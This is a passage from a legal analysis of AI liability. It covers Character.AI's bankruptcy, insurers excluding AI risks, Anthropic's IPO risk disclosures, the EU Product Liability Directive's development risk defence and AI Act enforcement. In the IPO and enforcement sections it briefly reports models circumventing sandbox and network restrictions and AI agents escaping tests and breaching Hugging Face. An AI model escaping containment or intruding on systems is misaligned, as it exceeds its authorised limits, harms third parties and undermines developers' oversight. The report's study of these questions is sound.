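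The company wants to use the bankruptcy to settle all the claims against it at once, including the state investigations. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private lawsuits against the company. States can usually keep enforcing their laws, but they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy. Families with unpaid claims generally share what remains after the company pays secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

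Character.AI's creditors may not have much money to share. Mint reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. Geoghegan (2026) reported in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that, by 3 December, two sales totalling $44.7 million were awaiting the court's approval and state attorneys general were asking for a week's delay. If all of that money went to creditors, it would cover between 45 and 89 per cent of the estimated liabilities. However, creditors will not get all of it, and the estimates may leave out much of the value of disputed claims. A family that had collected its settlement by October is far better off than one that had not yet sued.

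Google is the more promising defendant for new claimants. It licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, and it can pay. Since *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), a reorganisation plan cannot cancel victims' claims against anyone outside the bankruptcy unless the victims agree. The judge has also so far declined to approve the releases from liability that Disney and former employees negotiated, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* on the Swedish business site Realtid.

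Disney's part in the case shows a weakness in relying on an AI company's assets to pay claims. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to Character Technologies' technology, and before the bankruptcy it had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including the chief executive. Realtid reports that Disney expects to pay these people $180 million over three years. Forty-one states complained that the hiring had put off other bidders. Engineers can leave before creditors are paid, whereas a chemical company's factories would have remained. In the worked example, a developer with $10 billion still has $10 billion after the disaster, which may be optimistic if much of its value lies in its staff.

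### What insurers exclude and what they still cover

Insurance matters to victims partly because developers have limited money, but many insurers are now trying to avoid AI claims. Most American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which has published forms that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes the three main forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another excludes only defamation and similar harms, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

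Insurers took up the forms quickly. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that a review of state filings found 4,078 such exclusions by the end of July 2026, counting each state separately, and that 2,369 were already in force. There were none in mid-2025. These figures count filings, not policies, so they do not show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, a large insurer, told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that many traditional policies still cover AI losses.

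Insurers worry most about a failure that produces thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by aicentral, says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a flaw in a widely used model that hits all its users together. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance. In the insulin case, hundreds of pharmacies would claim in the same week, and spreading its risk across eleven states would not protect an insurer, because the same mistake would have caused every claim.

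Some insurers sell policies for AI, but these have large gaps. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The first condition is hard for a general-purpose model to meet, and no frontier model could meet the second. Insurance against cyberattacks does not fill these gaps because, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports, it usually excludes bodily injury.

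OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. This is the best figure for a developer's own cover, though OpenAI may have bought more since. The article adds that OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. The $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm in many recent American bills, and 0.6 per cent of the $50 billion loss in the worked example.

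If OpenAI insures itself, it will still have an incentive to be careful, because it will lose its own money. But victims will get no more than the company has, and no outside insurer will have a reason to inspect its models. Trout hopes that insurers will act almost like regulators, but this can happen only if they agree to cover the risk. While they refuse, a law requiring insurance could not easily work.

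### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell investors

Anthropic published its registration statement for a share offering in late October 2026. Companies must describe their risks in this document, and Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages to do so. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models and might not be able to insure itself adequately. For a catastrophe, there may be no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", with enough capacity or expertise. Anthropic also warned that this could leave it with large uninsured losses, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

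Risk sections are partly a formality, because shareholders have a harder time suing a company that warned them of a danger. But the statement about insurers fits what insurers are doing.

Anthropic could pay for a lot of harm itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That is well above the $25 billion that the developer in the worked example would need to have at stake for strict liability to make it do the testing. The judgment-proof problem would return only for larger harms. If the flaw could do $1 trillion of damage, a developer with $132 billion to lose would pay at most about $1.6 billion for testing that was worth $12 billion to society. Anthropic has also agreed to buy about $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, so in a bankruptcy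 its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

The filing also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. American nuclear operators had a similar reason to support an inspection body for one another's plants.

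OpenAI's equivalent document is not public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that the company had submitted a confidential draft, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* notes that the risk section remains private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a share offering in 2026 because the company is concentrating on safety. *OpenAI увидела риски в зависимости от Microsoft*, from the Russian technology site Ferra.ru, reports that an earlier document for investors listed litigation among OpenAI's main risks.

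Once a developer sells shares to the public, people harmed by its models can use its warnings to investors as evidence against it. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic disclosed in its filing that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". If one of its models later did serious damage that way, the victims' lawyers would read that sentence to the jury. If Anthropic had left it out, it would have risked a lawsuit from shareholders. A developer can still say that it did not foresee the particular accident, but securities law pushes it to disclose the general danger publicly in advance.

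## The EU Product Liability Directive and its defence for undiscoverable defects

People harmed by AI systems in the European Union will soon have an easier claim than the American families suing chatbot companies. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires them to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. This development risk defence is the closest European equivalent of the foreseeability defence.

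The Directive replaces one from 1985. It does not apply directly to companies, so each of the 27 member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market on or after that date. The original text left products launched on 9 December itself under neither directive, and the EU corrected this in May 2026. Models released earlier stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification could bring them under the new ones.

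### AI models as products

Under the Directive, software now counts as a product in the EU, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The EU adds in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, that companies providing AI systems are manufacturers. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

Under the directive, however, information is not a product, and the recitals give e-books and media files as examples. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia* between the design of a chatbot and the ideas it expressed. A European court may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a defect in software or just bad information.

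The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds an AI model exempted in this way into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects and the volunteers who wrote it are not. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large developer gives a model away partly to attract customers for its other services.

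### When a model is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and any ability it has to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This resembles Abungu's view that developers should answer for the unpredictability they choose.

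In the insulin case, the families could argue that the public is entitled to expect ordering software not to cancel medicine because a form has changed. Pharmacies were using the model to order stock, which is a foreseeable use. The families would not have to show that this failure was foreseeable.

A developer cannot make a defective model safe by listing every conceivable danger in its terms of use. This rule should discourage the vague warnings that Schachtman Law feared after *Beshada*. Releasing a better version also does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. This may reassure developers afraid to fix a model while victims are suing, but victims can still use the fix alongside other evidence.

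### Disclosure and presumptions

Victims of an AI system will rarely know how the developer tested it. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its records. If the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the system was defective.

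Germany has gone further than the Directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as suppliers and regulators, to disclose evidence. But third parties can withhold trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption against the developer.

A court also presumes a defect in two other situations:

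- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which could include duties under the EU's AI Act.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. This rule works much like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

Once the victims establish a defect, the court presumes that it caused their injuries if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

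The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Victims then only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and they do not have to explain how the model works internally. Where courts normally require a high degree of probability, this presumption might let victims win with a 60 per cent likelihood that would otherwise be too low.

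The developer can rebut all these presumptions, but Jones Day reports that Sweden regards them as reversing the burden of proof in practice. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts. This may make the last presumption easier to use.

### What the developer has to prove

If the victims prove a defect, or the court presumes one, the developer can invoke the development risk defence in Article 11. It must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

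Because the standard is "objective", a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance of a defect. The benchmark is the most advanced accessible research, which makes the standard stricter than the negligence standard that Choi describes. In the insulin case, eight months of clean test results would prove little if anyone in the world had a better test.

The defence also covers only defects that nobody could have discovered. A developer that knows about a flaw but does not know how to train it out cannot use the defence, although Justice Kanno accepted a similar argument in the Fukushima case.

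A harm that nobody foresaw may still have been discoverable. Anyone who had fed the ordering model a delivery notice in a new format might have seen it cancel an order. On a literal reading, the defence fails because the test was available, even though nobody thought to run it. The developer would reply that testers could not have known which of a million possible inputs to try. The Directive does not specify how extensive a search courts should assume. If they assume a very extensive one, the defence will protect developers only from liability for flaws that no existing method of testing could reveal.

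### A flaw that becomes discoverable in month seven

Suppose a developer launches a medical model in January 2027, runs it on its own servers and updates it every month. From the start, the model has a flaw that occasionally makes it recommend ten times the right dose of a drug. No existing test can reveal the flaw. In July, researchers publish a new way of inspecting models that can expose it. The developer doesn't read the paper and leaves the flaw in place.

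A patient who receives a dangerous dose in September should win a claim against the developer under the new Directive. A manufacturer controls a product for as long as it can supply updates, so the developer still controlled the model when the flaw became discoverable. Under the 1985 Directive, the developer would have had a good defence based on the state of knowledge in January, because only what was discoverable when the product went into circulation mattered.

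A court would probably reject the argument that the word "or" means the developer only has to prove its case for January. That reading would make the reference to control pointless, and the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control.

If the patient received the dose the day after the researchers published their paper revealing the defect, the developer would apparently still lose. The development risk defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, and makes no allowance for the time needed to fix it. Negligence law would give the developer a reasonable time to read the paper and respond.

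A patient who is injured in March and sues in September is a harder case if the developer still controls the model and the flaw became discoverable during that time. On a literal reading, the developer owes compensation for an injury that nobody could have prevented. This would be a hindsight standard like the one in *Beshada*, at least for discoveries made while the developer keeps control. A court could avoid this result by ignoring anything discovered after the injury. That seems the fairer reading, but the text does not require it.

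Now suppose the April update introduced the flaw. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after launch, but the Directive removes this exemption for software under their control. The developer could still use the development risk defence for an injury in May, because nobody could have discovered the flaw before July.

These rules give developers good reason to follow outside research and repair their models, but they may also encourage developers to give up control. A developer that delivers copies it cannot update can argue that the state of knowledge on the day of delivery applies. Stopping updates would not be enough, because a developer that is still able to supply them keeps control. A developer might also hesitate to fund public research on hidden flaws, because each new method for finding them could take away its defence.

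### How courts have read the defence

The main European ruling on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the 1985 Directive. Britain had worded the defence differently in its own law, allowing a manufacturer to escape liability if a producer of similar goods could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence.

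The judges agreed with the Commission that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge anywhere, not on the usual practices of the manufacturer's industry. But they dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law incorrectly.

The Court of Justice also held that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, but left national courts to decide what counts as accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had contrasted an American study in an international journal with similar research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. An article on Mondaq notes that digital search was still at an early stage in 1997, when the court ruled. Today an AI developer could find and translate such a paper in minutes, so a court might well treat it as accessible.

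By contrast, a rival's confidential test results are probably inaccessible to an AI developer. If the rival had found a flaw and kept quiet, a European court might therefore be more forgiving toward the developer than Judge Becker was in the asbestos litigation. The rival could hardly claim that the flaw was undiscoverable.

The English High Court read the defence narrowly in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that blood could carry the infection, but according to BIICL's summary of the case, there was no test for the virus in donated blood until 1989. The blood authority also pointed out that it had a duty to supply hospitals and could not withdraw from the market.

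Mr Justice Burton found for the victims. In his view, the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and it did not matter whether the authority could have avoided the infection. The development risk defence failed because the general defect was known, even if nobody could tell which bags were infected. He also considered the position if the defence did depend on finding the virus in a particular donation, which became possible only from March 1990. The authority was liable for earlier infections too, because a producer that knows of a risk and continues to supply the product does so at its own risk.

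This ruling could matter a great deal for AI, because developers know that their models sometimes invent facts but cannot predict which answers will be wrong. If an invented fact about a drug kills a patient, the patient's family could compare the answer to an infected bag of blood. The developer in the worked example knew there was a 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, so it could also struggle to argue that the risk was unknown.

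However, the known risk in the blood case was fairly specific, because doctors knew which disease transfusions could transmit, even if they could not detect the virus. "Models sometimes behave unexpectedly" is much vaguer, and if knowing that were enough to rule out the defence, no AI developer could ever use it. So the court again has to choose how broadly to describe the problem. In the insulin case, it might choose a description such as "models misread documents when the format changes". If that was known before the release, the developer would probably lose.

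The ruling is not binding in other European countries, and Britain has since left the EU. It is still a careful interpretation of the defence, whose wording has changed mainly in the time at which knowledge is judged. Northern Ireland is also due to adopt the new Directive. For the rest of the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software should count as a product. Its consultation runs until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

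### Which states keep the defence

Article 18 lets member states make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. States that already do so can continue if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Any new rule of this kind must cover only specific categories of products, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary.

The state then sends its proposal to the Commission and explains how it meets these conditions. It must wait six months, or until the Commission gives its non-binding opinion if that comes sooner. A government that wanted to remove the defence for frontier AI models could try to justify this on grounds of public security or public health, which the recitals mention. If it notified the Commission on 9 December 2026 and received no opinion, it could act in June 2027.

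Many states are late in transposing the directive into national law. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill in parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft.

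The table combines these reports with an August survey by Inside Privacy, a blog run by the law firm Covington. Some of the drafts may have changed since then.

| State | Latest reported stage | Development risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Law published | Kept, except for genetically engineered products |
| Hungary | Law adopted | Kept, with limits for medicines |
| Croatia | Law adopted | Kept |
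| Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Drafts published | Kept, in some cases with exceptions |
| Finland | Draft published | Excluded, as under its existing law |
| Austria | Draft, but no government bill | Not settled |
| Ireland | No draft published | Not settled |

The exceptions these law firms describe concern medicines and genetic engineering, not software. An AI developer could therefore use the defence in most states in the table, but not in Finland. A Finnish patient could win compensation while a Swedish patient with the same injury from the same model received nothing. Jones Day warns that such differences could encourage victims to sue in the most favourable court.

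Jones Day reports that Sweden and Germany want to keep insurance prices predictable and preserve incentives to innovate. Insurers will find it hard to price a defect that nobody can discover. But the implant and vaccine cases show that lawsuits can drive away even companies that have good defences. Finland's experience would be better evidence on whether removing the defence discourages new products, if researchers could separate the effect of removing it from other differences between Finland and its neighbours.

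Victims in states that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old national rules until their parliament acts. It is uncertain whether those rules cover software, and that uncertainty is one reason the EU replaced the 1985 Directive.

### A catastrophe under the Directive

If the insulin shortage happened in Europe, the families of the 150 dead could claim compensation. Only individuals, not companies, have a right to it, although consumer groups may sue on their behalf and insurers that have paid them may take over their claims. The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and damage to data, except any data used for work. The pharmacies could not claim their lost profits.

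These limits matter most when an AI system causes large-scale economic damage. Suppose a model's agents shut down factories for a week, costing their owners €20 billion, but injure nobody. Many recent American bills would count this as catastrophic harm, but the factory owners would recover nothing under the Directive.

Hugging Face would have no claim over the 2026 breach either, because it is a company. A person injured in a similar breach might also have no claim if the developer had never sold the model, because a developer is not liable if it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. But putting a product into service includes its first commercial use in the EU, and manufacturers include companies that make products for their own use. A developer that ran an internal model in a data centre in the EU might therefore be liable.

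It is also unclear how the Directive applies to deliberate misuse. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, the victims would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect the model to refuse to help. Courts may hesitate to call a model defective when a determined criminal got past its safeguards. But if the victims succeeded, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the terrorist.

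The EU withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. National fault law therefore governs most claims by companies or for purely economic loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back. In Italy, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liable party's insurer.

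The Directive does not cap a developer's liability. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the reform removes the earlier financial caps and a €500 threshold for property claims. Member states cannot add their own caps, so for injuries that the Directive covers, they could not adopt Trout's proposal for capped liability.

Under the Directive, member states could not make the AI developer exclusively liable. If a software company builds a defective model into its pharmacy system, victims can claim full compensation from that company or from the developer. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative may be liable too. This improves the victims' chances of being paid, but the developer's European partners may be much smaller than the developer.

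Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period. Even 25 years would have been too short for some of the asbestos workers in *Beshada*, though an AI failure would usually cause harm sooner.

The Directive does not solve the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes, and it does not require developers to carry insurance. Member states are allowed but not required to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. The European Commission must review the Directive by 9 December 2030 and report on, among other things, whether companies can buy product liability insurance.

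## The EU AI Act: fines and corrective orders after an unforeseen harm

The Product Liability Directive determines who compensates victims, often years after they were hurt. Regulators have to act much sooner, while the AI system that caused the harm may still be in use. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies directly to companies, lets regulators fine a company and order it to repair or withdraw a system. If a company followed the rules and its system still killed people, regulators could give it such an order but probably could not fine it.

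### Companies and systems under the Act

Most of the duties fall on the provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free.

Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* sets out this test, which covers many medical devices and lifts. Other systems are high-risk because of their purpose, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure among the areas in Annex III of the Act.

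The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models, which could do damage across the EU, as models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add others based on, for instance, their test results or number of users.

The software that cancelled the insulin orders would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not pharmacy stock. A recital published by the Future of Life Institute limits the Act's procedure for dangerous systems to systems that are high-risk, prohibited or in breach of transparency rules. Regulators might therefore have to act against the general-purpose model the software is built on, if that model is capable enough, or use a different law.

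### Where the duties refer to foreseeability

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using it as intended, and to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3 defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Because these duties cover only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, a provider that missed a risk nobody could reasonably have foreseen has not broken them.

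The defence weakens once the system is in use, because the provider must monitor how the system performs and evaluate any new risks it finds in the data. Monitoring may reveal a risk that was unforeseeable a few months earlier.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce "possible" systemic risks. "Possible" may be no broader than "reasonably foreseeable" here, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety and society.

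A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out the details. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. If a signatory's agents escape from a test and hack another company, the signatory will struggle to call the harm unforeseeable, because loss of control and hacking are both on the list.

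Signing the Code does not fully protect a company. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance with the law. Still, it would be hard to call a provider negligent for using a method the Commission had judged adequate.

The same amendments made foreseeability a condition of some of the Act's largest fines. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the provider did not intend a system for this purpose, the system breaks the ban only if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must correct misuse that people have observed or reported, so a provider cannot keep relying on its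 failure to foresee that misuse at launch. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Fines for breaking a rule

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It must first find that the provider broke a rule "intentionally or negligently" (European Commission, *Article 101*). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* notes that the percentage applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group.

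For high-risk systems, Article 99 sets the same maximum for breaches of the provider's main duties, but lists intent or negligence only as a factor in deciding the fine. This seems to allow a fine without fault. However, the EU's data protection law has a very similar list of factors, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the European Court of Justice held that fines under that law always require intent or negligence. The court might read Article 99 the same way. A regulator could reply that the legislature expressly required fault in Article 101 and could have done so in Article 99.

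In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a company was negligent if it could not have been unaware that it was breaking the law. If the same test applies under the AI Act, negligence depends on whether the provider could have foreseen the breach, not the harm. A developer that skipped compulsory testing could then be fined even if nobody could have foreseen the disaster, or if no disaster happened. Foreseeability of harm matters only where the duty refers to it, as in Article 9.

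### Orders that need no fault

The European Commission's *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The national authority must require the company to remove the danger, and the company must correct every such system it has supplied in the EU. These duties apply whether or not anyone could have foreseen the danger at launch. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

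*Article 93* of the Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. *Article 92* lets evaluators demand access to the model, including its source code.

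These requests are binding in practice, because a provider that deliberately or negligently ignores one can be fined under Article 101. A provider that did nothing wrong before the disaster can therefore still be fined afterwards if it refuses a request to withdraw the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the 2026 amendments, lists no changes to Articles 9, 55, 82, 93 or 101. The amendments mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The table shows the main current powers.

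| Power | What the regulator must show | Maximum fine | In practice, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against a compliant high-risk system | It still presents a risk | None for the harm itself | 2 December 2027 for Annex III purposes; 2 August 2028 for products |
| Fine on the provider of a high-risk system | A breach, and perhaps fault | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | The same dates |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model | It is necessary and appropriate | None unless the provider fails to comply | 2 August 2026 |
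| Fine on the provider of a general-purpose model | An intentional or negligent breach | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | 2 August 2026 |
| Fine for a banned image system | The purpose was banned, or the output was foreseeable and safeguards were inadequate | €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover | 2 December 2026 |

### An ambulance system that passes its assessment

Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 billion launches a system in March 2028 that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first. Annex III of the Act lists this use as high-risk. As with most systems on that list, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, and the system passes. The company has tested it with strong accents, hoax calls and network failures.

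During a heatwave in July, dozens of people in the same tower blocks ring within minutes of one another and describe the same symptoms. The system treats their calls as reports about a single patient and sends one ambulance. Over four days, 120 people die in two countries. This failure does not appear anywhere in the company's documents.

The company must report the deaths to the national authorities as soon as it establishes or suspects that its system caused them, and no later than ten days after learning of them. Its first report can be incomplete. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the company had built the system on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office instead.

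The authorities would first want to prevent more deaths. They could order the company to switch off call merging, or to withdraw the system until the company fixed it. Article 82 would let them intervene even if they found that the system complied with the Act.

Whether the authorities could also fine the company depends on how they describe the risk. If they describe it as a heatwave in tower blocks confusing the system, hardly anyone would have predicted it. But sending too few ambulances when many people call at once is an obvious danger for an emergency service, and an authority could say that Article 9 required the company to examine it. This is Abungu's choice of description again, but a regulator makes it instead of a court.

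The monitoring data might make the decision easier. If the system had wrongly merged a dozen calls in May and nobody at the company had looked, the authority could fine the company up to €60 million, or €500,000 for each death, for failing to monitor. If the company had monitored the system properly and the risk really was unforeseeable, the fine should be zero.

A company that disobeyed a corrective order from the AI Office would face a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover, and possibly daily penalties. On the most natural reading, the amendments cap the daily penalties at 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €270,000 a day in this case.

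The outcome could be different if the company had launched the system in November 2027. The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Selling more copies in 2028 would not bring the system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many ambulance services, must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway, but systems for private customers have no such deadline. A company might hesitate to redesign a dangerous system because a significant change would bring it under the Act.

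### Enforcement up to December 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at other companies were the first test of those powers. In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety measures, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models.

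Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research or development "before they are placed on the market". That could exclude the internal model that OpenAI blames for most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

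A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible response to the danger but an odd reading of the definition, because whether the law covers a test would depend on how the test turned out. A developer could not be sure beforehand which duties it had.

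The Commission may have a better argument if the developer also sells models with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires the developer to deal with risks from those models' development as well as their use. Bloomberg's sources said in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to connect the research model to one that the developer had put on the market.

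On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

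By 24 November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or ordered a model withdrawn over the incidents.

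### If fines followed outcomes instead of breaches

A legislature could drop the requirement of a breach and fine a provider whenever its system caused mass harm. The main argument is that legislators cannot write a rule against a failure that nobody has imagined. A provider that expected to pay for any disaster would also have a reason to do more than the rules require, an argument Weil makes for strict liability. An outcome-based fine could also cover losses that the Product Liability Directive does not, such as a week of lost production at a factory.

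But fines of the present size would add little incentive to test. In the earlier worked example, $300 million of testing lowers the chance of a disaster by 1.2 percentage points. If that developer has a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of that, or $600 million. If it pays the fine only after a disaster, testing reduces its expected fine by just $7.2 million. For the fine alone to make the testing worthwhile, it would have to exceed $25 billion, like the damages in that example. A maximum fine that large would require a turnover of more than $830 billion.

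A fine for skipping the testing works much better, because the regulator can impose it without waiting for a disaster. A $600 million fine is enough to deter a developer that thinks it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being caught. This only works if the regulator knows which tests to require and checks that developers run them.

Raising outcome-based fines into the billions would bring back the judgment-proof problem. It could also reduce victims' compensation, because a bankrupt developer's fine might compete with their claims unless the law ranked the fine below those claims.

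The other main objection to outcome-based fines is legal certainty. Companies have a right to know in advance what the law forbids, and in *Könecke* (1984) the Court of Justice held that any penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Supporters could point out that "your system must not kill 100 people" defines the forbidden result much more clearly than "identify reasonably foreseeable risks" does, but it would not tell a company how to avoid that result. A company that had taken every known precaution could still be punished, so the only sure way to avoid a fine would be not to release the system.

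EU law allows some penalties without fault. In *Hansen* (1990), the Court of Justice accepted that Denmark could punish an employer whose driver had broken the limits on driving hours, even though the employer was not to blame. However, the driver had broken a definite rule, and the employer could organise the work so that drivers kept to it. After a truly unforeseeable AI disaster, there may be no such rule.

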